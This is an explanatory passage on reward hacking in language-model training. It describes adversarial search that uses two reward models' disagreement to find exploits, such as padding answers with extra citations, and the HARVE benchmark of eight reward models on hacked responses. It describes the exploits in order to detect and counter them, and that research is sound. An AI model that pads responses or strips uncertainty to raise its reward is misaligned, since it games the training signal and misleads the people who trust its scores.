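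Bukharin and colleagues also tested how well disagreement between two reward models indicates quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among responses from the adversarial search. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding bad examples but adds noise when used as a constant penalty during policy training.

The method can miss errors that both reward models share. Suppose the target has head (1, 5) and the second model has head (1, −1). Three extra citations add 15 points under the target and subtract 3 under the second model, so the search finds the exploit. But if both models start with a citation weight of 5 and citations never vary in their training data, both add 15 points and the search misses the exploit. This could happen in practice, because the two models in the gold-model experiments differed only in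 the order of their training data.

Training on the new pairs can also overcorrect. The adversarial response is always the rejected one, so training on responses with extra citations would push w₂ below zero, and the reward model would start to penalize citations. Mixing in pairs where citations make no difference would prevent this, but someone would have to label them. In the experiments, adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the search tends to produce similar examples.

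Variety matters because reward models fail in different ways. *HARVE* tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and a hacked one. On average, they preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of hack. When the hack removed expressions of uncertainty, a 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response in only 21% of pairs. Larger models were not reliably better. *HARVE* edits the trained head to counter such hacks. In the two-feature example, removing the citation direction from head (1, 5) would leave head (1, 0). The developer first needs examples of the hack to find that direction.
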